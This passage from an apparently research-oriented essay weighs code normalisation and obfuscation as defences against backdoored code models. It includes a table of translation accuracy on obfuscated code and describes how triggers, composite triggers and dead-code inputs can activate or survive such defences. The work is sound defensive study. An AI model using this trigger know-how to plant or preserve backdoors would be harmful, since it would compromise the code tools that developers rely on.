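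The defender also has an easier goal than an author hiding from a classifier. To disable a backdoor, the defender only has to break the signal that the model has learned, even if normalised programs still differ in many other ways. The impossibility theorem therefore does not prevent the defender from removing a particular trigger. A classifier that still recognises 38 per cent of authors also does not show that a trigger would have survived in 38 per cent of files. If the normaliser has a working rule for the trigger, the attack can fail almost completely even though most authors remain identifiable. Composite triggers are harder to disable, because a model may respond to either part alone.

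### Obfuscation as an input defence

Since Tigress hides authors better than the normaliser does, a defender might obfuscate all code before a suspect model processes it. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a backdoored code model. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues divided existing defences into detecting poisoned data or triggered inputs, removing backdoors from trained models, and preventing them during training, but none of their examples obfuscates the input. The closest tested defence is CodePurify. Mu and colleagues designed it to replace only the suspicious part of a program, partly because the kind of random noise used to clean images can destroy the meaning of code. An obfuscator avoids that problem because it preserves what the program does.

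The defence would only be worthwhile if the model could still do its job. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this by having seven models without backdoors translate short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python. They obfuscated the programs in five mostly light ways, including renaming variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, stripping comments and spacing, and adding branches that never run. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed the tests.

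| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 |

The scores of the two strongest models barely changed, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 12 points. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B gained 13 points, which suggests that something other than understanding affected its scores, perhaps the cap on answer length. Asking each model to restore the obfuscated code before translating it mostly made the results worse. For GPT-4.1, this step corrected 69.8 per cent of the translations that obfuscation had broken, but it also broke 8.4 per cent of the much larger group that had stayed correct.

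Normalisers also rename identifiers and strip comments, so these results are mainly encouraging for normalisation. Adding dead branches is a bad idea for a defender. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi showed that a backdoor can respond to randomly generated dead code, so an obfuscator that inserts such code might activate it.

Defect detection seems to be more sensitive to obfuscation. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that obfuscation usually made language models worse at spotting vulnerabilities, often sharply, although some models improved on one collection of programs. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), which covers hardware designs, full obfuscation reduced one detector's accuracy from 67.2 to 15.5 per cent. That detector compared an altered design with the original, so every change the obfuscator made looked like a possible flaw. A model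 that reads a single function would probably lose less accuracy.

Part of the loss comes from missing names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model used the formula associated with that name to compute the answer, without tracing the code. Renaming the method removes this shortcut, which is a drawback for benign code, but it also removes a place where an attacker could put a trigger.

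None of these experiments tests anything as drastic as virtualisation. Tigress would presumably destroy triggers in names and loop forms, but it would also hide the loop that contains the defect, so a detector trained on ordinary C would find little it could use. A developer could train the detector on obfuscated code. The adapted attribution classifiers show that a model can learn something from such code, but recognising an author's favourite libraries is much easier than finding an error in a virtualised loop.

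Tigress also needs code that is part of a working program. Horlboge and colleagues spent about a month of one person's time setting up their GitHub projects and had to drop the files that still caused problems. Defect detectors and completion models, however, often have to work with incomplete code.
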